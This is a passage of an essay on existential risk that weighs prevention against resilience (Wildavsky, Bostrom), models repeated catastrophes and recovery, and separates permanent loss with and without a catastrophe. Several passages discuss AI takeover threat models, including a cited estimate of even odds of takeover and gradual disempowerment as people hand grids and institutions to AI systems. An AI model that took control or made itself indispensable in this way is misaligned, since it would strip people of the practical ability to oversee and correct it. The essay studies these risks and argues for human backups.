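A single weakness can also raise all three factors. When governments cooperate badly, they may be more likely to start a war, slower to respond to an outbreak and worse prepared to feed survivors. Suppose the pandemic figures are averages over two equally likely futures. If governments cooperate well, c, g and e are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.005. If they cooperate badly, the factors are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.015. The averages are still 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01, but the overall risk of extinction is 0.0575%, nearly twice the earlier figure. About 98% of that risk comes from the future with bad cooperation, so better diplomacy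 might achieve more than extra spending on any one layer.

The deadliest accident in aviation history shows how one emergency can disable the safeguards against another. In 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria diverted many flights to a smaller airport on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the usual taxiing route there, so crews had to taxi along the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of a similar problem with recovery plans, which may rely on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace.

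### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies put too much effort into prevention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that a society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. He used "resilience" more broadly than writers on refuges do, to mean learning from harm and recovering in better shape than before.

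The later article *Risk and Safety*, by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, argues that prevention often disappoints because people have to know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse, and frequently they can't. Wealth, knowledge and good organisation, by contrast, help against dangers that nobody predicted. The article cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every workplace hazard would. A safety rule that slows economic growth could therefore cause deaths.

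In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) reviews Wildavsky's book and describes its "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. In a market, for example, some firms go bankrupt and others learn from their mistakes. Wildavsky mocked the opposite approach as "trial without error". He preferred prevention only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

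Short finds much of this persuasive but thinks it goes too far. Wildavsky reasoned that life keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, so the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards existed before scientists discovered them, and that governments helped make life safer by monitoring public health. He also objects that Wildavsky looks mainly at total benefits and pays little attention to who suffers from the errors.

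### When nobody is left to learn

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, argues that trial and error cannot work for dangers that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People would have to foresee such dangers, act before any harm occurred and accept the cost. Bostrom does not discuss Wildavsky, but his argument implies a limit to the rule of sacrifice, because the rest of the market can learn from a firm's bankruptcy but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

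Bostrom's argument shows that prevention is necessary, but it doesn't show that people are good at it. His list of ways humanity could suddenly die out supports Wildavsky's doubts. He ranked them roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Nobody has yet built the self-replicating machines he had in mind. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. The list doesn't mention mirror bacteria, though it includes a category for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

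The two views are compatible if people separate errors they can survive from errors they can't. CrowdStrike's practice of sending each update to a few computers first is trial and error with limited losses. Nobody could test the release of mirror bacteria that way, because a few escaped cells might multiply and spread around the world. This case also nearly meets Wildavsky's own conditions for prevention. Scientists can describe the danger in advance, even if they disagree about how likely it is, and they know how to avoid it without giving up much.

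Superintelligence is a harder case. Not building it would also prevent the danger, but people might lose large medical and economic benefits, and rival countries would have to agree. Wildavsky's approach gives these drawbacks a lot of weight. They would still be worth accepting for someone who agrees with Christiano's November 2026 estimate that the odds of an AI takeover within three years are roughly even if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might reasonably prefer to continue developing AI and correct mistakes along the way.

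### Recovering only to face the same dangers

Even if some people survive a catastrophe, civilisation may take a very long time to recover. Hiroshima recovered its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, with support from the rest of Japan. Rome did not return to its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

The rebuilt society might also be worse. In a 2023 book chapter on collapse and recovery, the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield writes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or last forever, though he does not rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. Hungry survivors might accept a dictator who controlled the food, and a military bunker would be better at preserving a chain of command than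 at preserving a parliament. On the other hand, survivors of a nuclear war might be more determined to prevent another, and today's institutions are not the best possible. It is uncertain whether a collapse would make government worse in the long run, so it would be reckless to rely on recovery deliberately.

A recovered civilisation would also face many of the old dangers again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that it might recover in a less robust form and then die out in a later disaster. A simple model shows how this changes the halving rule. Let d be the chance that an industrial civilisation suffers a global catastrophe before it has made itself safe. Each catastrophe ends in extinction with probability e. Otherwise the survivors rebuild and face the same odds as before. If X is the chance that humanity eventually dies out, then:

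X = d × (e + (1 − e) × X)

Solving for X gives:

X = d × e / (1 − d × (1 − e))

With invented values, the results are:

| Chance of a catastrophe, d | Chance it ends in extinction, e | Eventual extinction, X |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |
| 45% | 10% | 8% |

Halving e now removes only about a third of the risk, because the extra survivors go on to face another catastrophe, whereas halving d removes 84%, because it also makes every later round safer. If d is a few percent, second rounds are rare and the original rule still holds almost exactly. The case for prevention therefore gets stronger as a civilisation's technology becomes more dangerous.

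The model assumes that survivors always rebuild and never learn. If they learned from the first catastrophe, as Wildavsky would expect, refuges would be more valuable than the table suggests. If too little easily mined fuel remained for them to rebuild industry, they might avoid the dangers of modern technology but remain exposed to natural disasters.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

Any permanent loss, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment, must happen either with a civilisation-scale catastrophe or without one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total risk into two parts:

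P(loss) = P(loss and catastrophe) + P(loss without catastrophe)

The first term equals the chance of a catastrophe, k, multiplied by the chance of a permanent loss once one has happened. If Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe, and s is the chance of a permanent loss without one, the split becomes:

P(loss) = k × (1 − Q) + s

This holds whatever the causes are, but the paper does not estimate the quantities. If k is 10%, Q is 86% and s is 3%, the total risk is 4.4%. Even perfect refuges that raised Q to 100% would leave a 3% risk. Real refuges would do worse, because people who came out alive could still find an AI in control, and that would count as a failure in Q.

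Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by Q alone. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a milder catastrophe, which causes permanent loss 5% of the time, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which causes it half the time. If prevention cut the chance of the milder kind from 8% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 4.4% to 4.1%, but Q would also fall, from 86% to about 73%, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would be severe. An official who looked only at the chance of recovery would wrongly conclude that prevention had made things worse.

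The risk s can grow without anyone making an obviously bad decision. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system balance its grid, and stop training human controllers because the system does the job well. Twenty years later, its directors would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but nobody could run the grid without it. If the same thing happened in government, finance, medicine and the military, people could keep their formal authority but lose the practical ability to use it.

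Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People often hand over work and can usually take it back, so evidence that they depend heavily on AI would not prove that they had permanently lost control.

Preventing this kind of loss requires some of the same redundancy that would help in a blackout, including human skills, independent equipment and workable alternatives to the AI. People also need the legal power to challenge its decisions. Unlike a refuge, these backups need regular use while everything still works. The electricity company, for example, could keep a team of trained controllers and have them run the grid by hand several times a year.
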